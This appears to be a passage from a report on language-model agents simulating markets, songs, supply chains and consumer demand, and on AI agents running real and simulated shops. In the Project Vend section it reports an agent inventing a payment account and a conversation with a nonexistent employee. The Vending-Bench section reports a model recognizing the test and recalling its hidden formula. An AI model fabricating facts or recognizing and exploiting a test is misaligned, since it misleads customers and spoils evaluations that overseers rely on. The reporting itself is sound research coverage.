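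GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash price the asset correctly, at 60, in markets made up of their own copies. When Saxena and colleagues placed each model with five Qwen3-14B agents, both abandoned that price and followed the trend because doing so earned more. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned about what the other agents would forecast, earned more than they did and made the bubbles sharper, while GPT-5 Mini adjusted cautiously and slowed the bubbles down. Neither reaction appeared in the single-model tests.

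### Orders in a supply chain

In the beer game, a classic business school exercise, a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a manufacturer each decide how much to order from the next firm up the chain. Deliveries take time, so small changes in customer demand turn into large swings in orders further up. In *Cognitive Heterogeneity and Behavioral Biases in Multi-Stage Supply Chains*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) had language models play all four roles for 20 rounds and repeated each setup 32 times. They ran the game with and without information sharing among the four firms, and compared the variance of the orders with that in two human replications from 2023.

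| Team | Median, no sharing | Median, sharing | Mean, no sharing | Mean, sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 | 39 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 29 | 18 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 | 58 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 31 | 14 |
| People, University of Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | 8,434 | 4,347 |
| People, University of Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | 1,148 | 4,647 |

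The median order swing among simulated teams was similar to that among human teams, especially when the simulated teams used the weaker models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1. The simulated teams also gave too little weight to goods already on their way and so ordered them again, a well-known human mistake. But a few human teams had order swings so extreme that they raised the human mean to hundreds of times the median, and no simulated configuration came close. Typing errors or bored participants may account for some of those teams, but a manufacturer that sized a warehouse using the simulation would not be planning for such extremes.

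The missing extremes also make sharing information look like a more dependable remedy than it is. In a rank-based test, it reduced the variance by a statistically significant amount in all four simulated configurations but in only one of the two human replications.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced one weak agent with a stronger one. In the example they show, with DeepSeek models and no information sharing, upgrading the agent at one firm upstream of the retailer lowered that firm's costs but raised the costs of the whole supply chain.

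### Songs with visible popularity

In 2006 the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts published an experiment called Music Lab. Thousands of people listened to 48 unknown songs and downloaded the ones they liked. Some couldn't see what others chose. The rest were split among several parallel "worlds" and could see how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Showing the download counts made the hits bigger, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

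*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 13 models and 48 newly generated songs, which the agents read as lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favorite genres. It picked four songs by title, read them and decided which to recommend. For each model, 1,440 agents chose independently, and their choices measured each song's intrinsic appeal. Agents in another 16 worlds, with 720 agents each, saw a running count of recommendations. In half of these worlds the songs appeared in random order (weak influence), and in the other half the most recommended songs came first (strong influence).

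The table shows how closely the songs' later shares of recommendations correlated with the choices of the first 30 agents in the same world. The appeal columns show how closely intrinsic appeal correlated with the songs' shares of recommendations in the whole world, including those from the early agents.

| | First 30, weak influence | Appeal, weak influence | First 30, strong influence | Appeal, strong influence |
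|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Five reasoning models, average | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Eight other models, average | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

The first 30 agents' choices predicted songs' later shares better than the songs' appeal did in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence (all but GPT-5) and in all 13 under strong influence. People also followed early movers when the list put popular songs first, but otherwise they mostly chose based on the songs themselves.

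Part of the difference between people and models arises because the agents are more alike before they see any counts. The models' independent choices were concentrated on fewer songs than people's, so 30 agents reveal more about the tastes of their whole population than 30 people do about theirs. This similarity cannot explain the result for Gemma 3 4B, where later agents almost exactly reproduced a ranking that had very little to do with the songs.

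In human crowds, popularity also came to match appeal more closely over time. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history into halves and compared popularity with appeal in each half. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds, from 0.63 to 0.77 on average under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, it improved in some worlds and worsened in others, and the average change under strong influence was about zero. The match might still have improved in the simulated crowds over a longer run.

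More capable models herded less. Under strong influence, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and how far its recommendations moved from the independent ones was −0.85. GPT-5's recommendations moved about as far as people's did, and three of the reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people under strong influence. All of the models are older than the best ones now available, so the measured amount of herding is probably out of date. However, models with higher scores did not reliably correct themselves.

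Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison is loose. People heard music, chose how many songs to try, and downloaded songs for themselves instead of recommending them. They were also much more likely than the models to pick songs near the top of a list, which would inflate human herding under strong influence and make the models look less extreme.

### When a larger group changes the answer

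Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested how adding agents affects a simulation in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (*PNAS*, 2026). They used a simple game. In each encounter, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and the game continues until nearly all the agents use the same word.

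Flint and colleagues measured each model's initial preference between the words, then compared it with the word that groups settled on. They used eleven word pairs and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B). To simulate large groups with less computation, they recorded each model's probability of choosing either word for every possible memory, then sampled the agents' choices from those probabilities.

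Interaction in groups sometimes amplified a preference the model already had, sometimes created one, and sometimes reversed one. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98% and groups of 1,000 every time. Llama 3.1 leaned toward "straight" over "gay" on its own, but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay".

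A group can reverse its agents' initial preference because that preference describes only an agent with an empty memory. After a few encounters, an agent responds to a history of matches and mismatches, and a model may respond more strongly to one word in that history than to the other. This slight bias determines the outcome in a large group, where chance averages out. In a small group, a chance early run of one word determines the outcome before the bias has much effect. Testing a single agent without a history would not reveal the bias.

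As a simulated group grows, repeated runs agree more closely. A forecaster could easily mistake this agreement for precision, but the runs are only converging on a property of the model, and different models converge on different answers. For example, when choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agents settled on "his", even though their starting preferences were nearly identical.

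Adding agents does not always make runs agree. In the song experiment, worlds of 720 agents still ended with different hits, probably because a running count always includes the first choices, while Flint and colleagues' agents remember only their last five encounters. Their game is also very different from a market, with two words, identical agents who can all meet, and no facts about the outside world. It does not show how large the effect would be for a product or a policy.

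### An economy checked against households

Some simulations try to reproduce a whole economy. In *EconAgent* (2023), simulated people decide how much to work and spend, while a government and a central bank follow fixed rules for taxes and interest rates. Inflation and unemployment moved more plausibly than in older simulations with rule-based agents. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, *EconAgent* captured the usual link between unemployment and output but missed the one between unemployment and inflation. When *Shachi* (2025) ran the same economy with different language models, the indicators moved with every model, but in different ways.

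A simulated economy can produce a plausible unemployment rate even if its households behave implausibly, because many kinds of behavior can add up to the same rate. In *Do LLM Agents Really Mimic Humans?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared the agents' individual answers with those of real people in the Survey of Consumer Expectations, a regular survey of American households. The agents reacted too weakly to trends, gave answers that were too similar, and showed signs of having seen the data in training.

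Their remedy was to supply the reasoning. They mapped, step by step, how an economic shock affects a household's decisions and checked the links against published research. A household's characteristics strengthen or weaken each link, so the same shock can affect two households differently. Before an agent answers, the system finds the relevant chain of causes and adds it to the prompt. This brought the answers closer to the human trends and restored some of the variety between households, in the survey test and in the EconAgent economy.

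Liu and colleagues' success depended on having human answers to check against, decades of research to supply the causes, and a test of individual households before letting them interact. A company simulating the launch of a new kind of product usually has none of these. Following the human trends is also easier than predicting the next turn in the economy.

Scale is another obstacle. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) notes that such simulations typically contain a few hundred or a thousand agents, and that some reach larger numbers by using one query to decide for a whole group. Everyone in the group then acts alike.

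### Too little herding and too much

Henning and colleagues' AI traders followed one another less than people do, while Hashemi and colleagues' AI music recommenders followed one another more. Both studies included GPT-4o, so differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, and something about the tasks must matter. GPT-4o traders kept the share price within about one unit of its true value, but crowds of GPT-4o music recommenders were less predictable than human crowds at both levels of influence.

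The most convincing candidate explanation is that some prompts contain a right answer and others don't. A trader who knows the dividend and the interest rate can calculate what the share is worth and ignore everyone else. An agent can't tell from a list of song titles which songs are good, and the only number in the list is the recommendation count. This explanation fits the markets in which the strongest models stuck to 60. It explains less well why stronger models also herded less on songs, unless they form firmer opinions from the lyrics.

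Using agents that are too alike can also produce both errors. Some real traders know the price is too high but buy anyway, hoping to sell to somebody else, and a few of them can start a bubble. Some real listeners don't care what is popular, and they help a good song recover. A crowd of copies lacks both kinds of people, so everyone tends to respond the way the model usually does, whether that is calculating what an asset is worth or following the popularity count. However, the herding persisted when Hashemi and colleagues gave their agents different ages, countries and favorite genres.

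The training text may also contribute, because financial writing often warns against chasing prices, while writing about music usually treats popularity as a recommendation. The finding that simulated investors bought less of a stock after it went viral fits this idea, although trading costs and the instructions they were given may account for much of that result.

Two experiments would help separate these explanations. One would hide the dividend from the traders, so they could not calculate a value. The other would show the music agents a trustworthy quality score next to each count. If herding depends on whether agents can work out the right answer, the traders should start to herd and the music agents should stop.

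Most consumer products are more like the songs. Nobody can calculate what a new snack is worth, and online shops display ratings and bestseller lists, so a simulated launch with visible sales is likely to exaggerate the early leader's success. Goods that people buy to resell, such as limited-edition sneakers or concert tickets, are more like the shares, and a simulation may fail to reproduce the rush to buy them.

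## What a wrong forecast costs when a price or order depends on it

A forecast error that barely affects a seller's choice of price can leave the same seller with a warehouse of unsold goods.

### One forecast, several decisions

Suppose people's willingness to pay for a product is normally distributed with a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of $3, and each unit costs the seller nothing. A language model simulates these people with the right mean but a standard deviation of only $0.72, or 24% of the true figure. Lam and colleagues measured about the same ratio for GPT-5.4's personas, which tend to give their group's typical answer.

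The seller wants the price p that brings in the most revenue per person:

revenue = p × [1 − Φ((p − 10) ÷ σ)]

σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, so the bracket is the share of people who would pay at least p. With σ at $3, revenue peaks at a price of $7.74, when 774 of every 1,000 people buy, for about $5,990 in total. With σ at $0.72, it peaks at $8.71, because the most that simulated people would pay clusters so closely around $10 that almost all of them seem willing to pay a little less.

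A seller who charges $8.71 takes in about $5,800, which is $190 (3.2%) less than the seller could have earned with a perfect forecast. But the simulation forecast 963 buyers and revenue of $8,390. Only 666 people buy, so revenue falls 31% short of the forecast. A seller who had stocked 963 units would have 297 left over.

Leftover stock doesn't reduce profit when units are free, so the table repeats the calculation with a cost for each unit. The last two columns show the seller's profit as a share of the best possible profit, first if the seller makes each unit to order, then if the seller buys stock for the forecast number of buyers and throws away any unsold units.

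| Unit cost | Best price | Simulation's price | Buyers forecast, per 1,000 | Actual buyers, per 1,000 | Profit, made to order | Profit, stock bought on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $7.74 | $8.71 | 963 | 666 | 97% | 97% |
| $4 | $9.00 | $8.94 | 930 | 638 | 100% | 63% |
| $8 | $10.96 | $9.57 | 725 | 557 | 79% | a loss |
| $11 | $12.97 | $11.32 | 33 | 330 | 33% | 3% |

At a unit cost of $4, the simulation's price is almost right, by luck. A seller who makes each unit to order loses nothing, but one who buys 930 units on the forecast and sells 638 gives up more than a third of the profit. At $8, buying stock on the forecast loses about $470 per 1,000 people. At $11, the forecast is too low instead of too high, because only people willing to pay unusually high prices are worth selling to, and the simulation contains few of them.

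*Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) surveyed 488 people about how often they bought small treats and how much the last one cost. It estimated demand at each price by counting the purchases of everyone whose last treat cost at least that much. Here too, a language model with no training on the survey led to the same price as the paper's best method, 300 yuan (about $43), but overestimated how much people would buy. It forecast 1.197 purchases per person per month at that price, while the 97 people held out for testing averaged 0.317.

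A seller who ordered stock based on that forecast would have about 880 unsold units per 1,000 customers. If each unit cost 50 yuan, the seller would earn 35 yuan per customer, instead of 79 with the right stock. At 150 yuan per unit, the seller would lose 84 yuan per customer. Past spending is only a rough measure of willingness to pay, and 97 people is a small sample, but the forecast was almost four times too high.

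### Scoring a forecast by the decision it leads to

Baek, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-SAA*, propose judging a model's forecast by the quality of the decisions it produces. They first prompt a language model for many outcomes, such as the willingness to pay of many simulated buyers. They then treat the list as if it were the population and choose the decision that does best on average across it, a procedure that statisticians call sample average approximation. Finally, they score that decision on real data:

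competitive ratio = reward from the chosen decision ÷ reward from the best possible decision

A ratio of 1 means the forecast caused no loss. In the $10 example, the ratio for the price alone is 0.97 when units are free and 0.33 when they cost $11. When the goal is to minimize cost, the ratio is the lowest possible cost divided by the actual cost, so 1 is still the best score.

A poor forecast can lead to a good decision by luck, as the simulation did at a unit cost of $4. Baek and colleagues therefore vary conditions such as the unit cost and report both the average and worst ratios. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 on three problems.

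#### Choosing a sushi menu

In the first problem, a seller can offer only some of ten kinds of sushi. The real population is 600 people in Japan who ranked all ten. A customer is worth 10 points if their favorite is on the menu, 5 if the best available is their second favorite, 3.3 if it is their third, and so on.

The table covers menus with room for about two kinds of sushi. In the easy version, every kind takes up the same space, but in the hard version popular kinds take up more, so the seller cannot simply pick the favorites. The worst case is the lowest ratio that any combination of sizes and menu space could produce. The distance column shows the Wasserstein distance between the forecast and real rankings, which here is roughly the share of sushi pairs that the forecast would have to reorder to match the real rankings.

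| Source of the forecast | Distance | Ratio, easy version | Ratio, hard version | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| True popularity of each kind | – | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 5 real people | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 15 real people | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o, no personas | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o, personas | 0.24 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
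| GPT-4o, a score for each kind | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-mini, no personas | 0.30 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5-mini, personas | 0.22 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.38 |

The models usually beat random rankings, and some did about as well as a sample of 15 real people. Ranking by true popularity worked well in the easy version and badly in the hard one. It doesn't account for space or for the chance that two popular kinds please the same customers, in which case the second adds little to the menu.

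The size of the models' advantage depends on how the test scores second choices. When Baek and colleagues gave almost as many points for a customer's second and third favorites as for the first, the random rankings scored 0.94 in the easy version and GPT-4o scored 0.98. The sushi rankings have also been public for years, so the models' training data may include information about them.

#### Why a random guess can look accurate

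The random rankings were as close to the real ones as GPT-4o's, and closer than those of five real people, yet they produced much worse menus. They had the smallest distance in the paper's main comparison, but outside it, asking GPT-4o to score each kind of sushi gave a smaller distance of 0.20, and using 30 real people gave 0.19.

A less accurate forecast can lead to a better decision. Suppose 60% of a restaurant's customers prefer salmon to egg, and the restaurant has room for only one of the two dishes. A random forecast splits customers evenly between the dishes, so it is off by 10 percentage points. A model whose personas are all alike predicts that everybody prefers salmon, so it is off by 40 points. The random forecast is four times closer to the truth, but it doesn't help the restaurant choose, while the other forecast correctly leads it to pick salmon.

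A forecast's distance falls when it has the right amount of variety, but the menu decision here depends only on which dish is ahead. Variety does matter for some decisions, as with the $11 product. GPT-5-mini's results also show that a closer forecast can lead to a worse decision. Adding personas cut its distance from 0.30 to 0.22 but lowered its ratio in the easy version from 0.96 to 0.69.

#### Personas that match nobody in particular

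Baek and colleagues also checked whether the personas matched the people they described. They gave GPT-4o a person's sex, age group, current home and childhood home, and compared the ranking it produced with that person's real one. The average distance was 0.367, against 0.369 when they compared each ranking with those of people picked at random, so the personal details barely helped GPT-4o predict an individual's tastes. Random rankings had an average distance of 0.497, so GPT-4o did predict Japanese tastes in general better than chance.

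Personas still improved GPT-4o's menus, most in the hard version. Baek and colleagues suggest that personas lead a model to cover more of a population's range of tastes, which can help even if each taste is assigned to the wrong person. Results from the other models give this explanation mixed support. Personas raised the worst case for Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large 3 but slightly lowered their ratios in the easy version. They made GPT-5-mini's menus worse in every column of the table.

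#### Pricing cocoa

The second problem uses bids from 100 people in the Philippines for each of six cocoa products. The bidders started with ordinary cocoa worth 44 pesos and bid to swap it for a better product, in auctions where bidding honestly was the best strategy. Baek and colleagues told the models that the bids ranged from 0 to 100 pesos and used the same range for the random forecast.

| Source of the forecast | Distance, in pesos | Ratio, unit cost 0 to 32 pesos | Ratio, unit cost 0 to 100 pesos |
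|---|---|---|---|
| Random bids | 20.9 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o, one buyer per call | 17.1 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, one persona per call | 15.7 | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, 25 buyers per call | 13.8 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 5 real bids | 11.9 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 20 real bids | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

With low unit costs, GPT-4o's personas led to better prices than 20 real bids. When the unit cost could be as high as 100 pesos, none of the three GPT-4o methods in the table did better than random bids, and five real bids did better than all three. Asking GPT-4o for five likely bids and the probability of each worked better, with a ratio of 0.75, but 20 real bids still led to better prices. As in the $10 example, when the unit cost is high, only the buyers willing to pay the most are worth selling to, so the price has to be right for them.

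Much of the models' success at low costs comes from round numbers. People tend to bid amounts that end in 0 or 5, and so do the simulated buyers. Suppose 20 of 100 people would pay at most 50 pesos extra, or 94 in total. A seller who charges 94 keeps all 20, and one who charges 95 loses them all, so the best price is often the highest one before such a drop in demand. A model that predicts where the drops occur can find a good price even if it gets their size wrong. This advantage would shrink in a real shop if people round their bids but not their buying decisions.

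#### Stocking trousers

In the third problem, a shop decides how many of each of 300 kinds of H&M trousers to stock for a week. For each item, the models read a description and saw the average and spread of weekly sales for 100 other items, then forecast those two figures for the item. The comparison forecast for every item was based on the pooled sales of all 300, so it used more information than the random rankings and bids did.

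All four models had about the same average ratio as the pooled forecast, but their worst cases were substantially better. A shop that orders many products at ordinary costs would have gained little from using the models. Their forecasts were closer to real sales by Wasserstein distance, but the pooled forecast was closer by Kolmogorov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

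### Forecasting errors and ordering errors

A shop can end up with the wrong stock because its forecast was wrong or because it ordered the wrong amount for that forecast. Suppose weekly demand averages 100 units with a standard deviation of 30, and a lost sale costs 19 times as much as a leftover unit. The shop should order enough to meet demand in 95% of weeks, which is 149 units. If the forecast has the right average but a standard deviation of 7.2, the same rule gives 112 units, and the shop runs out in about 35% of weeks because the forecast understated how much demand varies.

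To study ordering errors alone, an experimenter can tell the model exactly how demand behaves. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, did this with GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B. The newsvendor problem takes its name from a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before knowing how many people will want one. In their version, a product sells for 12 francs, leftovers are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. The best order satisfies

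chance that demand is no higher than the order = (price − unit cost) ÷ price

This share is called the critical fractile. If a unit costs 3 francs, the share is 75% and the best order is 225. If a unit costs 9 francs, the share is 25% and the best order is 75. Each model ordered for 15 rounds and learned the actual demand after each one. The table compares the models' average orders with those of people in an experiment published in 2000. The profits are the expected earnings, in francs per round, of a seller who placed that average order every time.

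| | Order at a unit cost of 3 | Expected profit | Order at a unit cost of 9 | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,013 | 75 | 113 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

All three models' orders leaned toward the average demand of about 150. When units were cheap, GPT-4 ordered 43 too few, which cost it less than 4% of the possible profit. When units were expensive, regularly ordering more than 150 would lose money, and all three models ordered more than that. When the unit cost tripled, GPT-4 reduced its order by only 7 units instead of the optimal 150.

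The models also reacted to each round's demand as if it predicted the next, despite having information that the odds never changed. After the largest misses, GPT-4o moved its order toward the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

Liu, Chen and Zhong conclude that these errors come from the models' architecture, because they persisted when the prompt gave the formula. Their conclusion fits GPT-4, which sometimes worked out the right quantity and then adjusted it to reduce the risk of leftovers, and LLaMA-8B, which made calculation mistakes. It does not fit GPT-4o, whose average orders were within 0.11% of the best ones when the prompt included the formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. LLaMA-8B's average orders missed the best ones by as much as 11%.

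In another study, GPT-4o did much better without the formula. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a similar newsvendor problem. All three ordered close to the best quantity, with far less variation than people. One possible reason is that the instructions included worked examples of the profit calculation, which may have led the models to calculate the order too. How well a model orders under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how well it will order under another.

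#### Letting a formula place the order

If a model forecasts well but orders badly, a shop can use the model's forecast and let a formula set the order. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared the possible ways to divide this work between model and formula in 1,320 simulated stocking problems, some with invented demand and some with real H&M sales. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash, scored as profit divided by what a shop would earn if it met all demand with no leftovers. Losses count as zero. When used alone, the formula relied on a simple average and spread of past demand. In the problems with unreliable delivery, one order in four never arrived.

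| Who forecasts | Who orders | Invented demand, reliable delivery | Real sales, reliable delivery | Unreliable delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Formula | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model | Model | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Model | Formula | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |
| Formula, as advice | Model | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |

With reliable delivery, the best method was to use the model for forecasting and the formula for ordering. The model's forecasts helped most when demand was clearly rising or falling. They hurt slightly when demand fluctuated around a fixed level, because the model sometimes mistook random variation for a trend. The gap between the second and third rows, 0.05 to 0.08, roughly measures the loss from the model's ordering errors. With unreliable delivery, the formula did badly because it assumes that every order arrives, while the model could infer that one had gone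 missing.

Like GPT-4, Gemini 3 Flash ignored costs when it chose the orders itself. As the critical fractile rises from 50% to 95%, a shop should stock more to avoid running out. But the share of periods that ended with leftover stock rose only from 74% to 76% when the model ordered alone, compared with a rise from 59% to 69% when it made the forecast and the formula set the order.

Dividing the work did not help every model. *SabreAgent* (2026) reports that Grok 4.1 Fast's overall score on the same benchmark rose from 0.459 when it ordered alone to 0.493 when it only forecast, but GPT-5 Mini scored about 0.46 both ways.

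*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (2026) found that a system in which a model gathers the facts and a mathematical solver computes the order did significantly better than GPT-4o alone over 70 scenarios. In one scenario, a shop had room for only 80 units, but GPT-4o advised it to reorder whenever stock fell to 89 or below and to bring the total up to 80.

A newer model can write the ordering rule itself. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) describes a rule that GPT-5.6 Sol designed for a shop that loses a sale whenever it runs out of stock. The rule starts from a target stock level, subtracts both the stock the shop expects to have when the order arrives and an allowance for uncertainty, and caps the result at the largest order the shop can place. Without the allowance, it is the same as a rule researchers already knew. Following a fixed rule avoids the new mistakes a model can make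 each time it places an order, but the shop still needs a forecast because the right target depends on how many people will come to buy.

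## Agents that stock and price a shop on their own forecasts

A person can reject an implausible demand forecast, as a grocer probably would if a simulation showed that 92% of adults bought from the same coffee chain last year. An AI agent that runs a shop forecasts demand, sets prices and orders stock itself, and often the only check on its forecast is the shop's sales. Sales are a weak check because they depend partly on the price and stock the agent chose.

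### What an agent can learn from its own sales

In the earlier example, 60% of customers would buy at $3 and 40% at $4, so $3 brings in more revenue. If an agent instead forecasts 60% and 58%, it will charge $4 and expect 58% of customers to buy, but only 40% will. The forecast was clearly wrong, but from this one sales figure the agent can't tell whether customers are more sensitive to price than it assumed or fewer of them want the product at any price.

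An agent that settles on the second explanation lowers both figures by 18 points, to 42% at $3 and 40% at $4. By those figures, $4 still brings in more per customer ($1.60 against $1.26), so the agent keeps the price. From then on, 40% of customers buy, as the revised forecast predicted. The shop could be earning $1.80 per customer at $3, but the agent can only discover this by trying another price. Because its forecasts keep matching sales, it expects such a trial to waste money.

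Limited stock also hides demand, since a shop can't sell more than it has. Suppose customers want 5, 10 or 15 cans of a drink a day with equal probability, and the agent stocks 10, the true average. It sells 5, 10 or 10, an average of 8.3. If it uses that average as its next forecast and stocks 8, it sells 5, 8 or 8, an average of 7. Repeating this lowers the order to 7 and then to 6, where it stays, although customers still want an average of 10 a day.

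Human shopkeepers can make both mistakes, but they also hear customers complain that the drink has run out or costs less next door. An agent gets such information only if somebody sets up a way for it to receive it, and the agent then has to act on what it learns.

### Claude's office shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop that the AI developer ran in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025 with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. The shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and a tablet for checkout. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop at a loss, choosing the products, setting the prices, reordering stock and chatting with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

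Four of its mistakes concerned demand or price:

- It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator that held the same drink for free, and carried on after a customer pointed this out.
- It raised a price in response to high demand only once, when it moved Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95.
- A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind.
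- It quoted prices for metal cubes, which had become a fad in the office, without looking up what they cost, and so sold them at a loss. Buying a large batch of cubes caused the steepest fall in the shop's value.

Only the first two are clearly failures to judge what people would buy at a given price. The Irn-Bru customer had already said what they would pay, so the agent had nothing to forecast. The cubes sold well, but the agent didn't know its own costs.

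Its other mistakes had little to do with demand. Employees talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. It offered 25% off to Anthropic staff, who made up 99% of the customers by one employee's estimate, so a $4 item would have brought in about $3.01 on average. It announced that it would drop discount codes, then brought them back within days. It also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist and invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be a helpful assistant made it too ready to grant requests, a habit that would have lost money even with perfect demand forecasts.

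It is impossible to tell how much of the loss came from bad forecasts, because Anthropic did not break the loss down by mistake or publish the agent's sales forecasts. The customers were also unusual, since many of them tried to make the agent misbehave.

Agents in other offices and on other models had the same trouble. Andon Labs wrote in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, let a customer who didn't want anything in stock buy credit for later at the happy-hour price, so the agent was in effect borrowing money on terrible terms.

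### What changed in the second phase

The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published that December, covers a phase that used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent gained software for tracking customers and a browser for comparing suppliers' prices. Its inventory system now always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also send payment links to collect money before ordering goods, which removed the need to forecast demand, at least for special orders.

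Anthropic says one of the most effective changes was requiring the agent to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic.

Anthropic also made a second agent the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money despite the chief executive, which shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both ran on the same model.

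The shop's weekly losses largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady profits from October. Anthropic-branded stress balls sold best, at a margin above 40%, while hats with the shop's own name sold at a 50% loss. Anthropic does not know why the agent priced the hats so low.

This is good evidence that an agent with better tools can run a small shop at a profit, but weak evidence that the agent got better at forecasting. The model, tools, procedures and range of products all changed within a few months, the shop added machines in New York and London, and employees grew tired of haggling. Most of the changes that Anthropic credits improved the agent's knowledge of costs and delivery times, which are easier to look up than how many people will want a hat.

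Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try the system in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the agent there started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. No demand forecast would remove the risk of customers trying to trick an agent.

### Scores in simulated shops

Project Vend grew out of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that Andon Labs published in early 2025 to test whether agents can stay on task for a long time. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and one machine in San Francisco, finds suppliers by email, and runs the business for a simulated year. Sales depend on price, weekday, season and weather, and the score is the final bank balance.

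The table lists some of the scores from September 2026, averaged over five or six runs per model and rounded to the nearest $100. The more recent scores come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,600 |
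| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 |

Every model in the table made money. *Vending-Bench 2*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, roughly four times the best score.

The balance is a poor measure of forecasting, though. Andon Labs attributes the best results to working steadily all year and buying cheaply, by haggling or finding better suppliers. Some suppliers in the simulation cheat or go out of business, and an agent that forecasts demand well can still overpay for stock.

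An agent may also already know the formula behind the benchmark's simulated customers, which no real shopkeeper would. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 placed 12th. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' account that the model recognized the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. This knowledge evidently didn't help much, because the agent bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

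Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is a harsher test, in which agents think up their own businesses, run them and sell to real customers. In December 2026, all 15 businesses that Andon Labs displayed were losing money, and ten had sold nothing. Together they had made 12 sales and lost $2,742. The largest loss, $503, came from a same-day printing service for funeral programs. Agents that misjudge what people want could produce these results, but so could a good idea on a website that nobody has visited. Many new businesses run by people also sell nothing at first.

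### Twenty machines for 180 days

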